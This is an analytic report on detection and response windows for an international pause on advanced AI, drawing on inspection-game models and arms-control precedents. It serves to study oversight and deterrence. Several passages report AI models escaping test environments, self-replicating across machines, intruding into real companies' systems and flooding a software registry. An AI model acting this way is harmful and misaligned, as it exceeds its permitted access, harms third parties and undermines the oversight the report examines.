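*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) argues that a state can often deter a dangerous act more easily by punishing the act than by punishing the harm. Suppose an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state waits for the harm, it can deter only people who own at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If it always fines the act, a fine of 100 deters anyone who owns at least 50. But the state then has to know which acts are dangerous before any harm occurs.

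### Inspections with a deadline

Becker's rule has no deadline, so a conviction counts the same whenever it comes. Mathematicians who study nuclear inspections have accounted for timing with inspection games, which model an inspector and a possible violator who each try to anticipate what the other will do.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, trace two kinds of game to the wording of the IAEA's 1972 agreement. The phrase "early detection" corresponds to "playing for time" games, in which each day of delay in finding a breach makes the result a little worse for the inspector. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, analysed a version in which both sides can adjust their plans as they go. The phrase "timely detection" corresponds to "critical time" games, in which the inspector wins only by finding the breach within a fixed period, which for nuclear material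 is the conversion time.

In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) used a game with a critical time to work out when inspections deter violations. In the simplest case, the year contains two critical periods, and the inspector can make one visit, at the end of either period. An operator who knew the date would cheat in the other period, so the inspector has to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. If a visit never misses a breach, this gives the inspector a 50% chance of catching a violator in time, and the penalty has to exceed the gain to deter cheating. If a visit misses 20% of breaches, the chance falls to 40% and the penalty has to be more than 1.5 times the gain.

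False alarms raise the necessary penalty further, because the risk of being falsely accused makes honesty less attractive. Suppose a visit to an honest operator has a 10% chance of producing a false accusation, and the operator's loss from one is half of what cheating would have gained. The penalty then has to be about 1.6 times the gain from cheating, according to the formula in Avenhaus and Krieger's book.

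The penalty needed for deterrence is much larger when the critical period is short. With one perfect visit a year and a critical period of a month, the inspector has a one in twelve chance of arriving in time, so the penalty has to be more than 11 times the gain. With a critical period of a day, it has to be more than 364 times the gain. Annual visits, however thorough, are close to useless against a breach that becomes irreversible in a day, unless they can also lead to a penalty for a breach months earlier.

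### A pause between two rival countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, had in mind proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China stop in 2035 and start again in 2040. In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other, and each can honour the pause or secretly carry on. Monitoring is continuous, and if one country cheats, the other may find out at any moment and restart its own programme.

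Gan gives each outcome a value, in arbitrary units. These are the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time (*T*) | 3.2 |
| Both honour the pause (*C*) | 2.5 |
| Both race openly (*R*) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out (*S*) | 0.6 |

The values come from assumptions about survival, power and cost. A country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at 4, and the two countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops advanced AI and 40% if both do. Developing it costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

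Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the rival pauses, advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, advancing yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Now suppose that monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average while a breach is going on, and that a finding is useful only in the first *w* months. The chance that monitoring finds nothing in that time is e^(−*mw*). A violator gets *T* if there is no finding in time, and *R* if there is one, because the rival then restarts and the two countries race. Cheating does not pay as long as

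e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* ≤ *C*.

Solving this for *m* gives the detection rate that deterrence needs:

*m* = ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

Gan's *w* is the response window defined at the start of this report: the time the violator needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example the violator needs 12 months and restarting takes no time, so *w* is 12. The logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383, which divided by 12 gives about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a breach and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the 12-month window.

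Becker's rule also shows that such weak monitoring can deter a country from breaking out. A country that breaks out hopes to get 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. If its rival finds out in time, it gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, a loss of 2.2. A 32% chance of losing 2.2 cancels out a gain of 0.7.

The countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan sets the price for each country at 27 units per monthly finding, so a rate of 0.032 costs about 0.86. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and neither country would spend more than that to protect it, which limits the rate to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Because 0.032 is below that limit, an agreement is possible at the start, but both countries will still race if each expects the other to.

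### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

A country that attempted a breakout under this monitoring would succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring deters a rational rival, which weighs the odds and decides not to try, but it would be a poor way to stop a rival that tried anyway.

To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 5%, a government would need a rate of ln(20)/12, or about 0.25 findings a month. This is about eight times the rate needed for deterrence and more than four times what either country would pay for. At Gan's price, that rate would cost 6.7 units to protect a gain of 1.5. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. The price of monitoring would have to fall by 78% to make the 5% standard affordable.

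This difference matters more the less confident one is that the rival will behave as the model predicts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its leaders misjudge the odds, or want dominance far more than Gan's values allow, and so attempt a breakout anyway. The overall chance of a successful breakout is then 6.8% with monitoring that merely deters, and 0.5% with the stricter standard. Governments might accept a 6.8% risk of a breach they could recover from, such as a single nuclear test by a rival that already has an arsenal. But 6.8% would be a very high risk if the breach could end human control over AI.

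### Why the response window shrinks

The lagging country needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because it relies heavily on the leader's ideas. In Gan's starting scenario, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leading country, and the rest comes from its own research. Once the leader stops, the lagging country has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it has to finish catching up mostly through its own research.

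That work speeds up during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months, even though neither is using it to develop stronger models. A country that breaks out after two years starts from the same level of AI as one that breaks out on the first day, but with 16 times as much computing power. It catches up sooner, so the other side has less time to respond:

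| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Findings a month needed to hold success to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.52 |

The countries will pay for a detection rate of at most 0.056. Deterrence requires a higher rate once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the five-year pause that Plan A calls for. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost each country more than the pause is worth.

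The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring and the speed of the response. Halving the price would let the agreement last at least until month 31.8, while doubling it would make any agreement impossible. If restarting took two months, the date would come eight months earlier, at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The countries could also gain time by carrying out the same safety research during the pause and checking each other's work, which would make the pause safer and therefore worth more to both. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5.

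All these figures assume that one country is clearly ahead. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were exactly equal, either could move ahead as soon as it began to cheat. In that case, if passing the rival were enough to win, the response window would be zero, and no finite amount of monitoring could deter a breakout.

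Merely passing the rival would probably not be enough, however. Gan finds that equal countries could keep up an agreement until month 12.4 if a decisive lead means as much progress as a country would make in the first 12 months of full-speed development. If six months' worth is enough, they could not begin one. Even in the main example, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to reach the most advanced AI in the model, in month 39.6, because its own research is much faster. The 12-month window therefore matters only if a country can use a temporary lead to gain something lasting.

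### Two extensions: shorter windows and later penalties

The next two calculations are this report's own. They use the values from Gan's paper, which describe countries in a treaty and may fit other violators badly.

A victim of model weight theft may have much less than 12 months to respond. If the response window is one day, deterrence requires a detection rate of 0.383 per day, or a mean detection time of about 2.6 days. The mean can be longer than the window because deterrence requires only a 32% chance that the victim notices the theft within the day. To hold the chance of a successful theft to 5%, the mean would have to be about eight hours.

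Ordinary companies are far from either figure. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days. If victims noticed intrusions at a constant rate, with the same median, they would notice only about 5% of them on the first day.

If the response took 12 hours longer, the window would shrink to half a day and the mean detection time would have to fall to 1.3 days.

Gan's values are probably too optimistic for theft by a state. A country whose breakout fails loses the pause, which it valued, but a spy agency whose theft fails may lose nothing and can try again next month. If it loses nothing, *R* equals *C* in the formula, and the necessary detection rate becomes infinite. Timely detection can still stop individual thefts, but it cannot deter them unless the agency also faces a penalty for failing.

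The other calculation concerns penalties that come late. Gan assumes that nobody can punish a country once its breakout has succeeded. If somebody can, the violator has to subtract the expected late penalty, *L*, from its prize of 3.2. *L* is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the violator will actually suffer it. The necessary chance of timely detection becomes

(*T* − *C* − *L*) / (*T* − *R* − *L*) = (0.7 − *L*) / (2.2 − *L*).

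| Expected late penalty | Chance of timely detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 0% |

If the expected late penalty is more than 0.7, which is everything the violator hoped to gain by cheating, the threat of punishment deters even if nobody ever detects a breach in time.

The penalty has to be larger than 0.7 if it is uncertain or slow. If the victim can identify and punish only half of all violators, the penalty has to exceed 1.4. If the victim can punish only one in ten, it has to exceed 7, which is more than twice the value of everything the violator has won, and Shavell's problem returns. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year treats a penalty five years away as about 62% of its nominal size, so even a penalty that is certain to come would have to exceed 1.1.

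A late penalty also has to meet the other conditions for punishment, so it is of little use against a violator that expects to become dominant. Because it comes too late to stop a breach, any violator that ignores the threat and goes ahead will succeed.

### Weak points in the model

Gan chose the values in the game and says that no evidence guides the most important ones, those placed on survival and control. Fairly small changes can reverse the result. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the countries would not pay for enough monitoring even on the first day. Leaders who believe that advanced AI will bring permanent dominance would surely value a breakout above 4. If the leader expected to win 60% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the pause, and the agreement could last only until month 2.9. Month 18.9 is best read as an illustration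 of how these factors interact.

Deterrence can fail if governments think a race is too dangerous to join. In the model of AI development from which Gan takes the response window, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80%, twice the figure in the game. If governments believed this, a country that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would be empty, so no amount of monitoring could deter its rival. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. An agreement could then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

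Barnett is more hopeful about enforcement. He acknowledges that leaders may not want to commit to extreme measures such as military force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also enforce the agreement. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different responses. A frightened government has a strong reason to disrupt a violator's project but little reason to start an equally dangerous one of its own. If so, Gan may have chosen the wrong response for the governments most likely to agree to a pause.

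Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Suppose instead that monitoring an honest country produces a false finding at a rate of 0.02 a month. Over a 36-month pause, there is a 51% chance of at least one, and if the other side responds by restarting, the agreement collapses although nobody broke it. Governments could investigate before responding, but that would use up part of the window. Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect inspection games over time* allows for both false alarms and missed breaches, in a game where the inspector's loss grows steadily with the delay. Gan accepts that false findings would need a more complicated model and could make cooperation harder. (Repeated renewals of the agreement, which the model also leaves out, could make it easier.)

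A country may also keep real evidence secret, as the United States probably did with its suspicions of a Chinese nuclear test for some time before 2026. A violator has less to fear than the model suggests if it will be exposed only when its rival is willing to reveal how it found out.

Finally, each country in the model is a single, rational decision-maker that knows the odds. In practice, deterrence depends on what the violator believes the odds are. If its leaders think the chance of timely detection is 20% when it is really 32%, they will expect a breakout to bring 2.76 rather than 2.5, and will go ahead. A company might also hide a project from its own government, or a general might care more about winning than about the cost.

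The problem grows with the number of possible violators. Suppose 20 groups could steal a model, and each has a 5% chance of trying despite monitoring that would deter a rational thief. If 68% of attempts succeed, the chance that at least one group gets the model is about 50%. The calculation does not cover accidents, which nobody chooses.

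## Shortening the time to detect and respond

The delay between a breach and an effective response has several parts, and shortening it requires knowing which part is longest, because better detection does little good if officials then spend a month debating how to respond.

### Six steps from breach to response

A breach first has to produce a signal, such as unusual network traffic. Someone has to notice the signal, work out who or what caused it, and report it to whoever has the power to act. Those people then have to decide what to do, and the action has to take effect. Everything up to and including the report usually counts as detection time, and the rest as response time. Identifying the cause can sometimes wait, since a company can cut a suspicious connection without knowing who is at the other end.

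| Step | How long it took in one case | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| A signal appears | Seismic stations registered North Korea's January 2016 test within 6 minutes | More sensors |
| Someone notices | One intrusion by a Claude model sat in Anthropic's records for at least 12 weeks | Automatic alarms, and staff to answer them |
| Someone identifies the culprit | OpenAI named its own models 5 days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Activity logs and shared evidence |
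| Someone reports it | The United States accused China in 2026 of a test in 2020 | Legal deadlines and agreed channels |
| Officials decide | Kennedy approved atmospheric tests 4 months after ordering preparations | Responses agreed in advance |
| The action takes effect | The first of those tests came 54 days after his approval | Equipment kept ready, or automatic controls |

Technology helps most with the first two steps and the last. Reporting and deciding are mainly political, because the people involved often have a reason to keep quiet or to wait. Attribution is partly technical and partly political, since a government may know who was responsible long before it is willing to say how it knows.

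Outsiders often cannot tell how long a developer took to detect an incident and how long it took to respond. OpenAI's models were already escaping from their test by 9 July 2026, and the public learned on 21 July that the models were OpenAI's. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what OpenAI had not disclosed by then, including how long it took to detect the breach and how long it then took to stop it.

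### Legal deadlines for reporting

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

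New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline but takes effect only on 1 January 2027 (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

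The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but does not set a number of days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and others have signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware that their model was involved.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
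| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 2027 | Yes |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| When the period starts | Discovery | The developer's finding that an incident occurred | Not specified in the Act |
| Does it cover stolen weights? | Only if someone dies or is injured | Only if someone dies or is injured | Yes, on the European Commission's reading; 5 days under the code |

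The last row matters most here because California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York and Illinois use the same definition. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a company's best model, and the company would have no duty under these laws to tell anyone until the theft had caused death or injury.

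Europe's rule is better on paper. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI products and probably leaves out most cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious security breaches, including cases where model weights leave the developer's control, but do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Commission's AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages.

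All these periods are long compared with the time it takes to steal a model. A thief with an uncapped gigabit connection could copy a one-terabyte model about 32 times in 72 hours and 160 times in 15 days. The periods also start only when the developer discovers the breach. If a company took 122 days to discover a spy, Mandiant's median for espionage, and then used all of California's 15 days, the state would hear about it after 137 days.

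A deadline that starts at discovery may even give a company a reason not to look for incidents. LawAI suggests requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures and to report any theft of unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the definition. Those changes could close the gap over stolen weights fairly easily, since the legislature would only have to delete the condition that the theft results in harm.

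Legislators mostly wanted these laws to help regulators learn from incidents, so it would be unfair to judge them by how quickly they warn regulators. The company that owns the machines can switch them off without waiting for a regulator, and Arnold and Llerena point out that having to write a full report could distract the staff who are trying to contain the problem. They suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. A fast notice is most useful when somebody else has to act, such as a cloud company that may be hosting a stolen copy of the model. California does not currently let its officials share incident reports with other developers who have the same weakness.

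### The White House Accord and the channel to Beijing

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The commitments are voluntary and concern internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

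Auditors could shorten the second step by finding that nobody reads a company's alarms. A good auditor might have caught a problem like Anthropic's undiscovered intrusions. But auditors examine a company's controls only periodically, so they will not be watching during the two hours it takes to transfer a file out.

A few days before the Accord, the United States and China agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, along with a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements and compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The two governments announced the channel in almost identical sentences, neither of which defines an incident or sets a deadline for telling the other government about one.

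A communication channel between governments can save a lot of time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the following year. A channel would also help with accidents, because a government whose own AI system has escaped may want help removing it. It would help much less with deliberate breaches, since a government that has stolen a model will not report it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a light but formal system for notifying incidents and sharing information, and describes it as relatively achievable.

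### Watching chips continuously

A device attached to each AI chip could monitor the chip continuously, whereas inspectors visit a data centre only occasionally. Governments would first have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to locate them. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, or each chip can answer messages from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location.

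The next task is to show what the chips are doing. One method is for the data centre to keep a register of its jobs and for inspectors to re-run a sample of them on machines that both sides trust. Both sides then add up the hours. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 95% of those hours, the rest would be enough to run 500 chips in secret for the whole month. That may be tolerable at one site, but a government that did the same at 100 such sites could run 50,000 chips in secret.

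A more direct method puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared job, and a protective casing destroys the chip if somebody opens it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, while most of the other methods needed years of research. Two years have now passed since that estimate, and no treaty requires such a device.

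Governments may also dislike how much monitoring reveals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a loop in which better monitoring makes agreement harder. Records of chip use could show a rival how fast a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. The country therefore restricts the records, the rival becomes less sure that the country is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand more access. Daley compares this to 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a full test ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismology could not settle which number was right, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

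### Chips that report and chips that refuse

The same secure processor could also enforce rules. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In one, chips report what they are doing, and governments retaliate if they see a violation. In the other, the chips block forbidden computations, such as a training run above some size that has not passed safety checks. Governments could change the rules only by jointly signing an update, so no country could suddenly abandon them.

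Refusal removes most of the six steps. Nobody has to notice a violation or meet about it, because officials made the decision when they wrote the rules. Aarne and Petrie still think reporting would probably make an agreement more stable than refusal would, provided it keeps the risks low while everyone complies. If one country secretly got around the refusal, its rivals' chips would still refuse, and the rivals might need a long time to remove the restrictions. With chips that only report, the rivals could drop the agreement as soon as they saw the violation, so the violator would gain only a small lead.

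They support this with a simple model of two rival countries. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race for AI dominance is worth *U*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe, and the first country to cheat has a probability *p* of winning if there is none, cheating does not pay as long as

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

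With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is above 74%. Fast reporting would keep *p* near 50%, because the other country would start racing almost at once. But if *U* is 2, meaning that winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%, and a modest head start might be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Even with reporting, both countries would own huge numbers of unrestricted chips, so one violation could start a sudden race using all the methods the agreement had forbidden.

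Aarne and Petrie also recognise that refusal would be better if breaking the rules briefly could bring catastrophe or a decisive advantage before anyone responded. They wrote in April 2025 that if chips reported in nearly real time, the violation would have to achieve this within perhaps "a matter of hours", which did not seem particularly plausible at the time.

Evidence from 2026 shows that several kinds of breach can become impossible to undo within a day. An AI model in Palisade's test spread through three machines in under three hours, and models under test at Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during runs of 10 to 34 hours. None of these breaches gave anyone a decisive advantage, and a state that stole a model would still need chips and time to benefit from it. A destructive cyberattack within hours looks more plausible than it did in 2025, but a country that suffered one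 would probably still have its nuclear weapons. The judgement therefore holds up fairly well for dominance, but it is a poor guide to theft and replication, which can become irreversible long before they give anyone a decisive advantage.

The figure of "hours" also assumes that the response is as fast as the report. In the model, the injured country responds by starting to race, which it can do immediately. Sabotage would take longer to arrange, and racing would not recover a stolen file.

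Aarne and Petrie suggest speeding up the last step with chips that stop working unless a government periodically renews their licence. If licences lasted 30 days, missing chips would stop within 30 days of the government's decision not to renew, and after 15 on average. One-day licences would stop them much sooner, but a failed server or a diplomatic dispute could then shut down data centres all over the world. If several governments had to sign every renewal, a country that had freed its own chips from the licence requirement could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

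Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, says monitoring "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He wants chips to report during the run, with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious runs. He also wants the two sides to agree in advance on escalating consequences, from extra inspections to the loss of access to each other's markets.

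This is right about stopping a breach, but it slightly understates the value of information. A government that learns of a run late can still punish whoever ordered it, if it has kept the power to do so. Daley also admits that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join such a scheme, because a warning to its rival would weaken that lead.

### Launching on warning

Officials can respond sooner if they have agreed on the response in advance, because they do not have to start their discussion from scratch. An automatic response removes the discussion altogether, but a false alarm then has the same effect as a real one.

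Nuclear powers have faced this choice for decades. A country that detects incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond by firing its own before they are hit. Strategists call this response launching on warning. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) cites estimates that in the late Cold War the United States could have launched about 90% of its Minuteman missiles within three minutes of an order. It also lists faulty American warnings in 1961, 1962, 1979 and 1980. In 1995 Russia's warning system detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and President Yeltsin opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

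These episodes may show that the safeguards work, since nobody fired, or that both countries were lucky. Wohlstetter, who had done much to publicise the danger of surprise attack, still opposed a policy of quick launch because it would "increase the nightmare possibility of nuclear war by mistake".

Some critics want governments to take weapons off alert, so that a launch would need hours or days of preparation. Defenders of the present arrangements reply that in a crisis both sides would rush to put their weapons back on alert, and each might mistake the other's preparations for an attack. Both critics and defenders want leaders to have more time, but at different points in a crisis. Ford, a former American arms control official, writes in *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time* (2010) that the critics worry more about accidents and the defenders more about deliberate attack.

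Ford proposes keeping the ability to launch on warning while reducing the temptation to use it. If a country's leaders and communications could survive an attack, its president could wait to see whether the missiles were real. Ford would also add missile defences to guard against small or accidental launches, although a rival might see them as a threat to its ability to retaliate.

The idea applies quite well to AI. A government that could recover from a rival's secret training run can take the time to check an alarm before acting on it, but one that expects to lose everything within days will be tempted to attack on the first suspicion.

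### When most alarms are false

When breaches are rare, even accurate equipment can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that monitors check 1,000 data centres once a day, for a total of 365,000 checks a year, and that one of those checks coincides with a real breach. Each check has a 99% chance of detecting a breach if there is one, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm if there isn't. In an average year the system would raise about 365 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would almost certainly be false.

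Further checks can fix this, at a cost in time. Suppose each extra check takes six hours, confirms 99% of real breaches and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms:

| Checks an alarm has passed | False alarms left per year | Chance that the alarm is real | Time since the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 0.3% | 0 hours |
| 2 | 3.65 | 21% | 6 hours |
| 3 | 0.04 | 96% | 12 hours |

The figures assume that the checks fail independently. If one software fault could cause all three to fail, the third row would be far too optimistic. Even if the figures are right, a government that waited for 96% confidence would act 12 hours after the first alarm, long after a thief with a fast connection would have finished.

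How it should respond to the first alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do. Bombing a data centre on a 0.3% chance that the alarm is real would be reckless, but pausing it for six hours while someone makes the second check might be reasonable. With 365 false alarms a year among 1,000 sites, each site would lose a little over two hours a year on average, and a developer can restart an interrupted training run from its last saved version. The first response could therefore be an automatic pause, and people who have seen the later checks could decide on anything harder to reverse.

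Even a pause that caused little disruption would face opposition. A rival could set off alarms to delay a competitor's work, or set off so many that operators stopped trusting the system. Armed forces are also unlikely to accept a device that could switch off their computers during a crisis. If they disconnected it, the other side would have to decide whether that was a breach.

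## Banning an earlier, slower step: precedents from arms control

Faster alarms and automatic pauses help little when a forbidden act takes only minutes. Governments can instead forbid or monitor a precursor, an earlier step that the act requires. They have done or considered this for missile defences, nuclear weapons, poison gas and nuclear tests.

If a state can turn diverted material into a bomb in 10 days and other governments need 60 days to respond, their response window is minus 50 days. If the state must first spend two years building a plant to make the material, and the law bans the plant too, the breach begins two years earlier and the window is 680 days. Other governments then have grounds to object, and perhaps a right to inspect, before the state has done most of the work.

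A good precursor passes four tests:

1. The breach needs it. If there is another route, a violator will take it.
2. It is slow. It has to last longer than detection and response together.
3. Outsiders can see it, ideally without the violator's permission.
4. It has few lawful uses, so that a ban costs honest people little and a sighting means something.

Passing all four tests is hard because the earliest steps give the most warning but usually have the most lawful uses. Every bomb programme needs electricity, for example, but power stations have too many lawful uses to ban.

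### Radars that took years to build

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each country relied on its ability to retaliate and feared that the other might suddenly put up a nationwide defence. The treaty capped interceptor missiles and their launchers, but a country could make interceptors fairly quickly and indoors. A defence also needed large radars to track incoming warheads, and these took years to build, during which satellites could see them.

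Large radars also had an important lawful use, warning of an attack, so the negotiators allowed new early-warning radars, but only on the edge of a country and facing outward. A radar there covers very little of its own country's airspace, so it is poor at guiding interceptors, and an enemy can easily destroy it. The treaty set no such limit on radars for tracking satellites.

In July 1983 American analysts found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 760 km from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Its receiver building would apparently stand 86 metres tall. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared the site with similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years before the discovery. By that estimate, detection took at least two years, even though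 the building was very large and American satellites watched the Soviet Union closely.

The United States still had a long warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* gave 1987 as the year the radar would start operating, which left about four years. A nationwide defence would have taken much longer. In 1988 the Pentagon's missile-defence office estimated that the Soviet Union could not finish one before 2000, even if it abandoned the treaty at once. The United States also had a response ready, because it had spent decades developing decoys and other devices to get its warheads past a defence.

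It was harder to tell what the radar was for. The Soviet government said it would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. The Los Angeles Times reported that it could act as the "battle manager" of a nationwide defence. But its antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while those of the radars that managed Moscow's permitted defence tilted at 25. The National Photographic Interpretation Center concluded that it was for early warning. American visitors in 1987 found an unfinished building with ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear blast. The Soviet Union had probably put an early-warning radar in a forbidden place to save money, because complying with the treaty would have meant building one or even two radars in the remote north-east.

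A slow precursor can also become faster or less necessary. In the 1970s the Soviet Union tested smaller radars that it could install at a site in about half a year, though a national network of them would still have taken years. By 1990 American designers planned to use infrared sensors for some of the radars' work, so a defence would have depended less on the step the treaty had singled out. Either country could also lawfully leave the treaty on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002.

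### Following the path to a bomb

Nuclear safeguards apply the same idea to a whole chain of steps. The IAEA defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain enough nuclear material, in metal form, for one bomb. In one example, a state diverts declared used fuel, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a site unknown to the agency. Analysts list the plausible paths for each country and set a target for detecting each step, such as a required probability of noticing a diversion within a given period. They consider only what the country could technically do, not what its government intends.

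Inspectors who watch several steps have several chances to notice a violation. If they have an independent 40% chance of noticing each of three steps, they have a 78% chance of noticing at least one. But if the last step takes two weeks and governments need a month to respond, noticing only that step would be too late, so the chance of noticing in time is 64%. Adding inspectors at the last step would raise the 78% but not the 64%.

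The agency also asks for early notice of new plants. Under its older rule, a state normally had to supply a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the building could be almost finished before the agency received the design. In 1992 the agency's board changed the deadline to when the state decides to build. The state must then send more details as the design and construction progress, and report relevant changes throughout the plant's life.

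Iran showed why the old deadline was too late. In August 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet accepted the newer rule, so it could argue that it did not have to supply the design until 180 days before uranium arrived. It accepted the newer rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one, which the agency said it could not do on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about a second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, days before the American, British and French leaders exposed it. Fordow was enriching uranium by January 2012, so other governments had more than two years of public warning. They imposed sanctions in that time, but these did not stop the plant from opening.

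If a state obeys the rule, the warning lasts as long as construction does, usually several years. If it hides the plant, the rule gives no warning by itself, but once intelligence services find the undeclared building site, the state cannot excuse itself by saying it planned to declare the plant later.

The burden falls on the civil nuclear industry, which has to open its designs, accounts and buildings to inspectors. Some people would ban civil nuclear technology altogether, to maximize the time a state would need to build a bomb. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, wrote that most people would consider ending nuclear power an unreasonable condition for a world without nuclear weapons, however much it simplified verification, but he thought significant restrictions on nuclear power were worth considering.

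### Chemicals on a list

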